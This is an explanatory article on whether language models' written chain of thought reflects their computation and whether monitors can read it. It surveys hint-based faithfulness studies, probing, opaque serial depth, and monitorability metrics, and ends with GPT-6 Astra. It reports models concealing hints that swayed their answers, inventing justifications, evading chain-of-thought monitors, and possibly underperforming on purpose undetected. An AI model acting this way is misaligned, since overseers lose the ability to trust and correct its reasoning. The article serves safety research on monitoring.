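Cui and colleagues conclude that strong guidance reduces shortcuts but also reduces the variety of solutions that the thoughts can still lead to. The evidence that it reduces variety is mixed. When they sampled 100 answers per problem from GPT-2, a modified Coconut gave 15.8 different answers on average and CoLaR only 3.2, as they expected, but SIM-CoT, which uses strong guidance, gave slightly more than CODI. Variety also did little to improve accuracy. With SIM-CoT, at least one of the 100 answers was right for about 70% of problems, but the most common answer was right for only 43%.

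The modified Coconut shows how much these rankings depend on details of training. Cui and colleagues kept some examples from the earlier training stages in the later ones, to preserve the learned connection between the model's hidden thoughts and written steps. That change alone raised GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.1% to 41.1% and closed most of its gap with written reasoning.

### Longer chains

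The written solutions that CODI and LOTUS replaced averaged fewer than 70 tokens. The longest chain that any of these models replaced completely was 246 tokens, for multiplying nine-digit numbers, and that model could only multiply. Models can write thousands of tokens when reasoning about competition problems or software, the tasks where writing also helps them most.

Extending LOTUS that far would take a lot of compute. It sets aside a position for every written token of a step, so a solution of 10,000 tokens would need about 10,000 positions, and each loop would have to update all of them. It might also need many more loops. About 99% of GSM8K solutions have six steps or fewer, and LOTUS runs six loops. When Fan and colleagues trained versions with fewer loops, accuracy fell to 68.1% with five and 52.6% with four. With two it was 14.6%, lower than with no hidden steps. If the number of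 loops has to grow with the number of dependent steps, LOTUS would lose most of its speed advantage on long serial solutions. It should keep more of it on problems with many independent parts.

Looped models that write avoid this difficulty because they can use a few loops for each token and write more tokens when a problem needs a longer solution. OpenAI appears to have built GPT-6 Astra this way.

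## Does written reasoning report what the model computed?

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it describes the factors and steps that produced the answer. Faithfulness is separate from accuracy, since a model can faithfully describe how it reached a wrong answer or give a right answer with a made-up justification.

Suppose a prompt contains a medical question and mentions that a professor favours option B. The model picks B because of the professor, but its reasoning omits this and discusses only the patient's symptoms. It might also cite the patient's fever as the deciding factor, even though it would have picked B without it. A model can also compute the answer before writing any reasoning, then write steps that the answer doesn't depend on. Researchers call all three unfaithful, but the last is often harmless, as when a teacher explains a sum she knows by heart.

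### Hints that change the answer

To look for omissions, researchers put something in the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, then check whether it does and whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023, using biases such as attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the worked examples so that the positions of the correct options followed a pattern. These biases changed the models' answers on hard reasoning tasks, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (nostalgebraist, 2024) explains that if two prompts differ only in the bias and lead to different answers, and neither chain of thought mentions the bias, then the text can't fully explain how the model got from the question to its answer.

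In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on two models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's opinion or leaked grading code, and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A model that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

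Young then tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hints, each pointing to a wrong answer. With the five kinds that added text to the prompt, the models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of 29,880 runs. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used per token had little relation to how often it acknowledged hints. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study.

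Young's hints were more explicit, which probably explains some of that difference. The scoring method also matters a great deal. Young scored every case in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint, and a separate system searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models. The table shows the percentage of cases each method counted as faithful.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and three judges |
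|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

For the professor's opinion, the result is about half when Claude Sonnet 4 grades the reasoning and nearly all when a keyword search does. The keyword search counts a passing mention of the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 may classify the same reasoning as not relying on the professor.

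*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026), a study from Redwood Research, includes a case that shows why judges disagree about faithfulness. An 87-year-old patient of sound mind refuses insulin, and leaked grading code lists seeking a legal guardian as the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 mentions the code several times in its private reasoning but concludes that the hospital should respect her refusal. Its visible response then chooses the guardian, defends that choice on ethical and legal grounds, and doesn't mention the code. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the reasoning faithful because it mentions the code and the final answer matches it. Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful because the reasoning argues against using the code. Both judgements are defensible, but the arguments in the visible response probably had little to do with the choice. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, DeepSeek-R1's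 overall score was close to the 39% in the Anthropic study.

Anthropic had written that its recent models no longer followed such hints often enough for the test to work. Redwood found that all ten Claude models it tested still followed them, as did 20 models from other developers. All 30 models acknowledged a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap was still 19 points after Redwood removed questions that the model could sometimes solve unaided. Young mentions a more extreme result by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is probably because a model can usually find a sound argument for a correct answer that looks complete without the hint.

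OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints unusually often and rarely mentioned them. But outsiders see only a summary of these models' reasoning, so the summary may have left out the hints.

How much a reader learns also depends on whether they see the private reasoning or only the visible answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), hints changed the answer in 10,506 cases. The models mentioned the hint only in their private reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, in both the reasoning and the visible answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The counts rely on keywords, so they include reasoning that mentions a hint only to reject it. Even so, someone who reads only the visible answers would miss most of the mentions of hints in the private reasoning.

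### Cutting and corrupting the chain

To test whether a model uses the steps it writes, which a hint test doesn't show, Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited the written reasoning of Claude models in 2023. They cut it short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, it probably didn't need that half. The results varied widely between tasks and also varied with model size. A model with 13 billion parameters relied on its reasoning more than smaller and larger ones did.

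*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* repeated this work and questioned whether the measure captures faithfulness. Removing the written steps changes little for a very small model, which can't make good use of them, or for a large model that can solve the problem directly. A medium-sized model depends on the steps most, so it looks the most faithful even if its written reasoning reflects its computation no better than the other models' does.

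Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested two such edits on five small models and four yes-or-no tasks. For each model and task, they took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. They then replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. When the task was to decide whether a sentence contains an anachronism, this edit changed more than half of the answers in every model, although written reasoning improved accuracy least on that task.

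The answers hardly depended on the text in the first test but depended on it heavily in the second. Both results make sense if the model can reach an answer either directly from the question or by following the written reasoning. It would then give its initial answer when there is no reasoning to read, and often follow a misleading argument when the text contains one. When both routes lead to the same answer, as they usually do in ordinary use, neither test can show which one the model took.

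It also isn't clear that a model should follow whatever reasoning is in the text. If a model ignores a planted mistake and gives the right answer, the test counts this as unfaithful, but Cox and colleagues point out that the model is arguably doing what users want.

These experiments mostly used questions that models can answer without much reasoning. But He and colleagues' test with filler showed that models relied heavily on their written reasoning in competition mathematics.

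### Answers that exist before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues also looked for the answer in the hidden states before the model had written any reasoning. Their prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the hidden state at the colon. For each layer, they averaged the states from examples where the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

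w = μ_yes − μ_no.

They predicted the answer to a new question by measuring how closely its hidden state pointed in the direction of w. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the models.

| Task | Accuracy, direct answer (%) | Accuracy, written reasoning (%) | AUC before reasoning |
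|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4 | 87.8 | 0.999 |
| Acceptable social behaviour | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0.996 |
| Plausible sentences about sports | 77.8 | 89.0 | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 |

Where written reasoning did not improve accuracy, the final answer was almost perfectly predictable before the model started writing. Predictions were weaker on logical deduction, where reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points. They were weaker still for the four other models, at 0.69 to 0.78. This suggests that the models often compute the answers to easy questions before they start writing but work out at least part of the harder ones in the text.

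Researchers may be able to read an answer from a hidden state even if the model's final answer can still change. In the sports task, the probe's AUC for Gemma 2 9B was 0.956, yet 52% of the model's correct answers changed when an ellipsis replaced the reasoning. The ellipsis may have caused some of these changes, because the model did much better when the prompt asked for a direct answer. Cox and colleagues think the probe picks up general concepts such as "implausible" rather than a stored answer.

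To test whether the direction w affects the answer, they then added a multiple of it to the hidden state at every token the model generated. This flipped answers more often than adding an equally long vector at right angles to w. In one example, the altered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify a wrong answer. In other cases, it stated only true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

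So steering a model towards an answer can make it invent reasons for that answer. The experiment doesn't show that an early commitment to an answer normally does this, because the researchers kept steering throughout the reasoning and while the model wrote its answer. They also tested one model trained to reason at length and had some success predicting its answers from its hidden states, but steering rarely changed those answers.

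### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the hidden computation that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 in a single pass. The computation follows two paths at once. One estimates the size of the sum, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". The other looks up the last digits, 6 and 9, in something like a memorised table and finds that the sum ends in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

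When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the trace showed no such procedure. The model learned to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions, and it learned to explain addition from people's written explanations. Ordinary training doesn't require the model's explanation to match the method it uses.

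The model wrote this explanation after the answer, so it isn't a chain of thought in the usual sense. If the model had written that 6 + 9 is 15 before answering, later passes could have used the 15, and the explanation would have been at least partly true.

Other models also add in ways unlike the school method. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and appear to add by rotating it, much like adding hours on a clock face. An ordinary written explanation of a sum would not mention this rotation.

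The Anthropic researchers also found Claude 3.5 Haiku inventing a step in its written reasoning. The model had to multiply cos(23423) by 5. It can't calculate that cosine directly, but the prompt said that the user had worked out the answer as 4. The model divided 4 by 5 in its hidden states and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. It then multiplied 0.8 by 5 to get 4, so it did use the step it had written, although the 0.8 didn't come from calculating a cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning ended at the new one. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model computed the root whatever answer the user suggested.

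Models can also invent reasons when the prompt contains no hint. Cox and colleagues describe work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models were systematically biased towards "yes" or "no", and their written reasoning justified the biased answers.

### Should researchers study hidden states instead?

In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should by default study the path of a model's hidden states and treat the written text as only a partial view of it. Adding written steps usually changes the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation at once, so Wang proposes changing one at a time, with a control that uses the same amount of computation.

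In Wang's own experiments, the best method depended on the task. On a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, methods that act on hidden states beat the best alternative by 1.9 points with equal compute. Text-based methods won by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine several facts. The set-up made finding those facts depend on a written plan. Methods that add computation, such as sampling and search, won by 3.4 points on competition mathematics. No method clearly won on programming.

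Wang also damaged the text while preserving the relevant hidden states, and vice versa. On the school math problems, damaging the hidden states lowered scores by 4.9 points more than damaging the text did, but on HotpotQA, damaging the text lowered them by 1.9 points more.

These results support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Hidden states did better on only one of the four existing benchmarks, and by a small margin. The comparison also tends to favour hidden states, because a transformer produces every word through them, while a model that reads a damaged sentence can often recover the missing information from the question. Wang accepts that the conclusion depends on the task and presents it as a working assumption. That assumption is reasonable for explaining how a model reasons, but a developer checking for misbehaviour only needs to know whether the text contains enough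 information to detect it.

### Did the hints require any reasoning?

A hint that directly states the answer takes so little computation that the model can use it in a single pass, without needing to write about it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) therefore tested whether models are more likely to mention clues that they can use only by reasoning in text.

METR first addressed a weakness in earlier tests, which could mistake corrections a model would have made anyway for undisclosed use of a hint. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet took the same 198 multiple-choice questions twice without hints, it corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers on the second attempt. METR instead used difficult math problems that had whole-number answers and that the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then solved one with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

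The 131 clues ranged from plainly stated answers to small puzzles. One clue, a note about a software change, gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also measured how well each model could decode each clue without writing anything. The three clues it took from Anthropic's tests were trivial for every model to decode.

METR collected 21,272 runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 or Qwen3-235B used a clue that it couldn't decode without written reasoning. Only three of those runs plausibly contained reasoning that neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of decoding it.

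This result depends on a lenient definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful because the calculation is visible, even though the model gives a false source for it. Under a strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on hard clues.

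METR also showed OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the prompt, and had it judge whether the model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. Even for trivial clues, it caught 99% on average. So reasoning that doesn't mention a clue can still look suspicious, for example if the model suddenly arrives at the answer to a very hard problem.

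Detection was easier in this test than it would be in real use. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on clues. The runs without clues came from easier problems and different prompts, so some of the differences o3 detected may have had nothing to do with the clues. False alarms would also be a problem if misbehaviour were rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for every correct one.

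*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) found a similar difference between easy and hard hints in 11 models. GPT-5.5 silently followed simple hints 38 percentage points more often than it would have picked the same wrong option without a hint. For hints that required calculation, this gap was no more than about 5 points in any model. As Dhoot acknowledges, this doesn't prove that harder hints force models to disclose them, because the models may just have been less willing or able to follow them.

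Dhoot also tested five families of coded hints and measured how much each model needed written reasoning to decode them. Some models could decode certain hints without writing, but they usually wrote about them anyway. Since they didn't need to, this may be a habit that training could remove. The concealment rate stayed below 30% for every combination of model and hint.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also object to hint tests, arguing that a report that leaves something out is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. On questions that require combining several facts, many of the chains of thought that failed hint tests passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models. Larger computation budgets also made the models mention hints much more often. The objection to the word "unfaithful" is fair, but readers still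 can't learn from a report why the model gave its answer if the report omits what decided it.

### Why useful steps can make an incomplete report

A useful written step has to contain what later passes need, but it doesn't have to show how the model got there. For example, the line "47 × 6 = 282" is equally useful to later passes whether the model multiplied digit by digit or recalled the product, and the line doesn't show which it did.

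There is even less reason for written reasoning to include a hint from the prompt. Attention can read the hint directly from every later position, so copying it into the reasoning doesn't help the model. An intermediate result, by contrast, exists only in hidden states until the model writes it down. We would therefore expect written reasoning to contain intermediate results more reliably than influences from the prompt, even if the model has no tendency to conceal anything.

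A hint can also change a model's answer without making any step of its reasoning false. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information can influence the many small choices a model makes while reasoning. Suppose a model weighs five considerations and chooses whichever of two options, B or C, most of them favour. If each consideration is equally likely to favour either option, the model chooses B half the time. If a hint raises the chance that each consideration favours B to 70%, the model chooses B about 84% of the time. The written considerations still determine the answer, and each may be reasonable, so a reader who checks them for errors may find none.

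Text also has to present steps one after another, while a transformer does much of its work in parallel, as in the two paths that added 36 and 59. Zaman and Srivastava see the resulting loss of information as a normal kind of compression. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that the same mismatch is a reason not to treat written reasoning as an explanation. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought presented it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

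The omitted factor could be important in medicine. Suppose a model reads a patient's file with a referral letter that already names a disease, then reasons from the symptoms to the same disease without mentioning the letter. A doctor can check the calculations and medical claims in the model's written reasoning, but removing the letter and running the model again several times would be a better way to find out whether the letter swayed the diagnosis.

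## When must a model put its reasoning into text, and is that changing?

To catch a model misbehaving, a reader doesn't need a complete account of its computation. It may be enough that the model has to write down certain steps because it couldn't do the task without them. Korbak and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers are in this position on sufficiently hard tasks. Their necessity argument has these premises:

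- Between one token and the next, a model can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence.
- Some tasks need a longer sequence.
- The model can continue past the limit only by turning an intermediate result into tokens, which it then reads back as input.

If all of this holds, the text of a successful solution contains intermediate results that the answer depends on. The transformer's design limits how many sequential steps one pass can perform, and it provides no way back to the first layer except through text. It is much harder to tell whether a particular task needs more sequential steps than one pass allows.

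Models may also write informative text when they don't have to. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) says that models struggle to leave information out of their reasoning even when instructed to. Training can change this habit, so it is a less secure basis for monitoring than a limit of the architecture, which training can't remove.

### How much fits between two tokens

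Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah quantify the limit with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that a network can perform without readable intermediate steps. In an ordinary transformer, every written token counts as a readable step, so the measure covers a single forward pass. Continuous thoughts and loops both increase opaque serial depth.

Their upper bound of 11,662 operations for the largest Gemma 3 model amounts to far fewer steps of reasoning. It comes to about 190 operations for each of the model's 62 layers, and most of these are probably parts of long sums. Adding up 5,000 products in pairs takes 13 rounds, and a layer has to compute several such sums one after another.

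The bound describes what a model's architecture can compute, but how much of that capacity the model uses depends on its weights. In He and colleagues' rotation test, Qwen3-32B failed almost completely without written steps after only four rotations, which a few layers can compute. Models today therefore probably write much of what they do because training hasn't taught them to do the same work in fewer passes, not because their depth forces them to. More training could change that without changing the architecture.

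The measure also assumes that people can read the tokens. If a model's text became unreadable, its calculated opaque serial depth would stay the same, even though the longest computation that nobody can follow would be much longer.

### 500 swaps and 500 scrambles

A long task doesn't always need a long sequence of steps. In the cup game, repeatedly combining 500 swaps in pairs takes only nine rounds, because nine doublings cover 512 swaps. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, a transformer with 41 layers could do this in one pass, so a well-trained model of that depth wouldn't need to write out its progress through the swaps.

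Now replace the swaps with a function that scrambles strings of 256 bits, like the hash functions used in cryptography. The task is to apply the function to a string, apply it again to the result, and so on 500 times. Pairing worked for the cups because a small table covers every combination of the 120 rearrangements. A table for two scrambles in a row would need 2²⁵⁶ entries, or about 10⁷⁷. For a well-designed function nobody knows a shortcut, so all 500 applications have to happen in sequence. (Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, either.)

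The difference comes from the size of the state. If the strings had only 7 bits, there would be 128 of them, and the model could build a table for two applications, then four, then eight, and so on, again finishing in about nine rounds.

Suppose one scramble of a 256-bit string takes two layers, which is optimistic. A 40-layer model can then do 20 scrambles in one forward pass, so it has to write an intermediate string into the text at least 24 times. At a little over 15 bits per token, each string takes at least 17 tokens, for a minimum of about 400 tokens in total. Training could not reduce this minimum unless it found a shortcut in the function.

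Very few people ask models to do this. Debugging a program or planning a project involves some steps that could be done in parallel and others that depend on earlier results, and nobody has worked out how many steps must be done in sequence. The necessity argument gives a reason to expect some steps in the text here, but it doesn't establish how many or which ones.

### What the text can leave out

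The argument shows that later passes can use the tokens, but people may not be able to understand them. For example, a model could write in abbreviations that readers misinterpret. Korbak lists drift from legible English as one of the main threats to monitoring, along with direct and indirect training pressure on the text and a shift to reasoning in hidden states.

Even a step that a model must write out can be very short. If a long comparison ends in a choice between two options, the model can record the choice in one word, and the considerations behind it can stay in the hidden states of earlier forward passes.

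A motive may not need any written steps. For example, an agent comparing bids from 40 suppliers will probably write out its calculations about prices, delivery dates and penalty clauses, because many of them depend on earlier results. But a preference for one supplier takes so little computation that the model can apply it in a single pass whenever a decision is close, and the architecture doesn't require the model to mention it. The reader would then see correct calculations that the agent really used, but not why it chose that supplier.

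Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so training gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad objectives there. But Pachocki adds that this won't make a model write out misaligned tendencies that don't rely on the chain of thought. Monitoring can cover only the additional capability that comes from reasoning in text. That is still valuable, since a model that can cause serious harm only by planning at length would have to do at least some of the planning in text that people can read.

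Even if the relevant information is in the text, a monitor may fail to extract it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, analyse this with mutual information, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a chain of thought C and a property Y of the output, such as whether the code cheats on its tests,

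I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before reading the chain and H(Y | C) is what remains afterwards. If half of all programs cheat, the uncertainty is one bit. If an ideal reader of the chain can always be 90% sure of the right answer, 0.47 bits remain, so the chain provides 0.53 bits. Anwar and colleagues show that the mutual information must be above zero for monitoring to work, but that this isn't sufficient. They call one of the possible losses the "information gap", which depends on how much of the available information the monitor can actually extract.

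### Measuring monitorability

Because of such gaps, OpenAI's researchers test the monitor and the model together. Their December 2025 paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of a model's behaviour. A model that reasons faithfully in French has low monitorability if the monitor doesn't understand French. The reasoning doesn't have to be a faithful account of the model's computation, as long as the monitor can predict the chosen property.

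The difficulty is knowing the right answer against which to check the monitor. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test, 13 evaluations in all:

- **Interventions** change something in the prompt, as in hint tests. In one example, the model answers a cybersecurity question after reading that its developer won't deploy it if it shows advanced knowledge. If accuracy falls, the monitor should find the reason in the text.
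- **Process tests** use problems with very few possible solutions. If every correct proof needs one of a few theorems, a correct answer should come with signs of one of them.
- **Outcome tests** use results that are easy to verify. If a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes all the tests, the model must have tampered with something, and the monitor has to notice this.

They score a monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it catches by the share of negative cases it clears:

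g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

(For interventions they use an adapted version.) A monitor that catches 80% of cheating runs and clears 95% of honest ones has a g-mean² of 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores zero. F1, a more common measure, changes with how often the model misbehaves. A monitor that is right about 99% of both kinds of run has an F1 of 0.99 if half the runs involve cheating, but only 0.17 if one in 1,000 does. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases, which makes comparisons between models fairer. However, g-mean² does not reflect the burden of false alarms. With one cheating run in 1,000, the same monitor would raise about ten false alarms for every correct one.

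### Longer chains and smaller models

Most of the reasoning models that Guan and colleagues tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers, and a monitor that saw everything generally did best. Results varied between tests. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reports very low monitorability on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user. Agreeing with someone takes little computation, so the necessity argument gives little reason to expect this motive to appear in the written reasoning.

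Monitorability tended to rise with the length of the reasoning. The researchers varied the reasoning effort of the same models, so the trend doesn't just reflect differences between models. But the trend doesn't prove that the longer text contained more steps the models needed, because a longer text also offers more opportunities to mention something by habit.

Model size had a less obvious effect. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more between written steps, but a very small model may be poor at using written steps at all. To study this, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to about 100, with larger models both deeper and wider. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and compared the models at equal scores on three capability tests.

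In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could come close to the performance of a larger model at low effort, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the drawbacks of using the smaller model, more computation per answer and slightly lower capability, a "monitorability tax". The result fits the necessity argument, since the smaller model has fewer layers between tokens and has to write more to get the same score. But the larger models were also wider and had more training, so depth may not be the main cause. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one clearly didn't fit the trend.

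The study also found little cause for concern about reinforcement learning. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then hardly changed. Guan and colleagues also found that monitors could get more information if the model was asked a follow-up question after it answered, such as whether it had used the hint. This helped most when the model had reasoned only briefly. The model's reasoning about the follow-up question was more informative than its reply alone.

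At the end of 2025, the researchers saw no particular reason to worry about the trends so far, provided that models reasoned at medium or high effort. They were much less optimistic about models that write little, because monitorability was generally low when a monitor saw only actions or short chains of thought.

### Better prediction means less need to write

Less than a year later, the company was considerably more pessimistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies two properties that should make a model harder to monitor. The first is no-CoT capability, or how well the model reasons without written steps. The second is controllability, or how well it can follow instructions about what its reasoning should look like. The researchers found that lower perplexity and some changes in architecture improve no-CoT capability,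 while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase controllability. They call both properties imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the tokens that actually follow the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ).

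A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were always guessing among eight equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Pretraining consists mostly of reducing perplexity on an enormous amount of text.

It makes sense that this would improve hidden computation. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The field measures 47 by 36 metres, an area of 1,692 square metres," without the calculation. To predict "1,692" well, the model has to work out the product in its hidden states, because during pretraining it can't insert steps before the number. The same applies to a crossword answer, the last line of a proof that skips some steps, or a character's reaction in a novel. Getting better at predicting such tokens lowers perplexity and improves what the model can do in a single pass. Some of the reduction in perplexity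 comes from memorised facts, so lower perplexity doesn't have to mean better reasoning, but the two are likely to improve together.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that a pretrained model's perplexity is strongly correlated with how well its finished version performs without written reasoning. This correlation is weak evidence of causation, because newer models usually have more layers, more data and better training, and any of these could improve both measures. However, OpenAI's study points in the same direction and the mechanism is plausible, so the link is probably causal.

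If it is, this is a bigger problem for monitoring than looped layers are. A developer can choose not to use loops, but lowering perplexity is the main purpose of pretraining, and no company is likely to give it up. Lowering perplexity would also leave opaque serial depth unchanged. A 100-layer transformer has the same upper limit after better training, but it uses more of what that limit allows. The necessity argument still holds for tasks beyond the limit, but in practice the model needs written reasoning for fewer tasks. draganover wants all leading developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, which would at least show how fast this is happening.

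Pachocki had described much of this in his September essay. He wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. First, better pretraining has made models much smarter even without written reasoning. Second, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, agents now reason while they talk to users, work with other AIs and operate tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of these exchanges, which makes it harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning itself.

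Evidence also comes from outside OpenAI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several developers before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The dispute over hidden reasoning became public with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1 September 2026, about two days before the model's release, *The Information* reported that Astra uses looped layers. According to Hashim, the report relied on an anonymous source who knew about the model's development. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, considers the report very likely true but notes that OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed it.

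Pachocki's reply, that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, is the company's statement about its own model. Depth is the relevant quantity because the necessity argument depends on it. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, and the reply is consistent with several designs. If GPT-4 has 100 layers, Astra could have 100 layers that run twice, 50 that run four times, or 200 separate layers that run once. As Raschka points out, the statement would also be true of a model without loops.

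The effect of doubling a model's depth depends on the task. For the scrambling function, it doubles the number of applications per pass, so the model needs to write out intermediate results half as often. In the cup game, going from 40 layers to 80 can let a transformer track about a thousand times as many swaps. More generally, doubling the depth helps little with strictly serial tasks, but it could let a model do many tasks that have a parallel shortcut entirely in its hidden states, if training found the shortcut. So Pachocki's number is good evidence that Astra can't do very long serial reasoning between tokens, but much weaker evidence that the amount of useful hidden reasoning has stayed about the same.

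OpenAI's system card for Astra, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors on the company's standard tests. Raschka notes that the card mostly links this to shorter, less informative reasoning. Astra's reasoning is also much more controllable. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about its form or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. If earlier models revealed information partly because they couldn't control what they wrote in their reasoning, that protection is now much weaker.

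The card also includes a test by AISI that put Astra's no-CoT horizon on mathematics at roughly 30 minutes of human time, far above the trend of earlier OpenAI models. AISI had little time for testing and warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. Until someone repeats the test on new problems, the result suggests a large increase but isn't a reliable measure of its size.

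Other results in the card support the necessity argument. OpenAI gave Astra mathematical side tasks that it couldn't solve without written reasoning, and a monitor with access to the reasoning and actions detected this work every time. The monitor was looking specifically for unrelated mathematics, which made detection easier. Monitoring was less reliable on tasks that needed little reasoning. In tests that gave Astra a reason to avoid detection, it sometimes got past monitors that read only its chain of thought. Monitors that also saw its actions missed fewer cases, but still missed some. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra secretly trying to underperform on a test. Giving a wrong answer on purpose takes very little computation, so the architecture doesn't force a model to write about it.

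### Did looping cause the decline?

OpenAI says that it didn't. Pachocki called chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. But the company's November study, which Pachocki helped supervise, found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps. Both can be true, since looping may add to a decline that would have happened anyway, and may add little if Astra loops only a little. OpenAI hasn't published a monitorability comparison of the same model trained with and without loops, which would settle the question.

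At equal accuracy, Astra uses fewer tokens than Sol. Raschka also doubts that looping is the cause, and argues that more capable models make fewer mistakes and so need less backtracking. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet Raschka sees no strong concern that Sol is much less interpretable than Luna.

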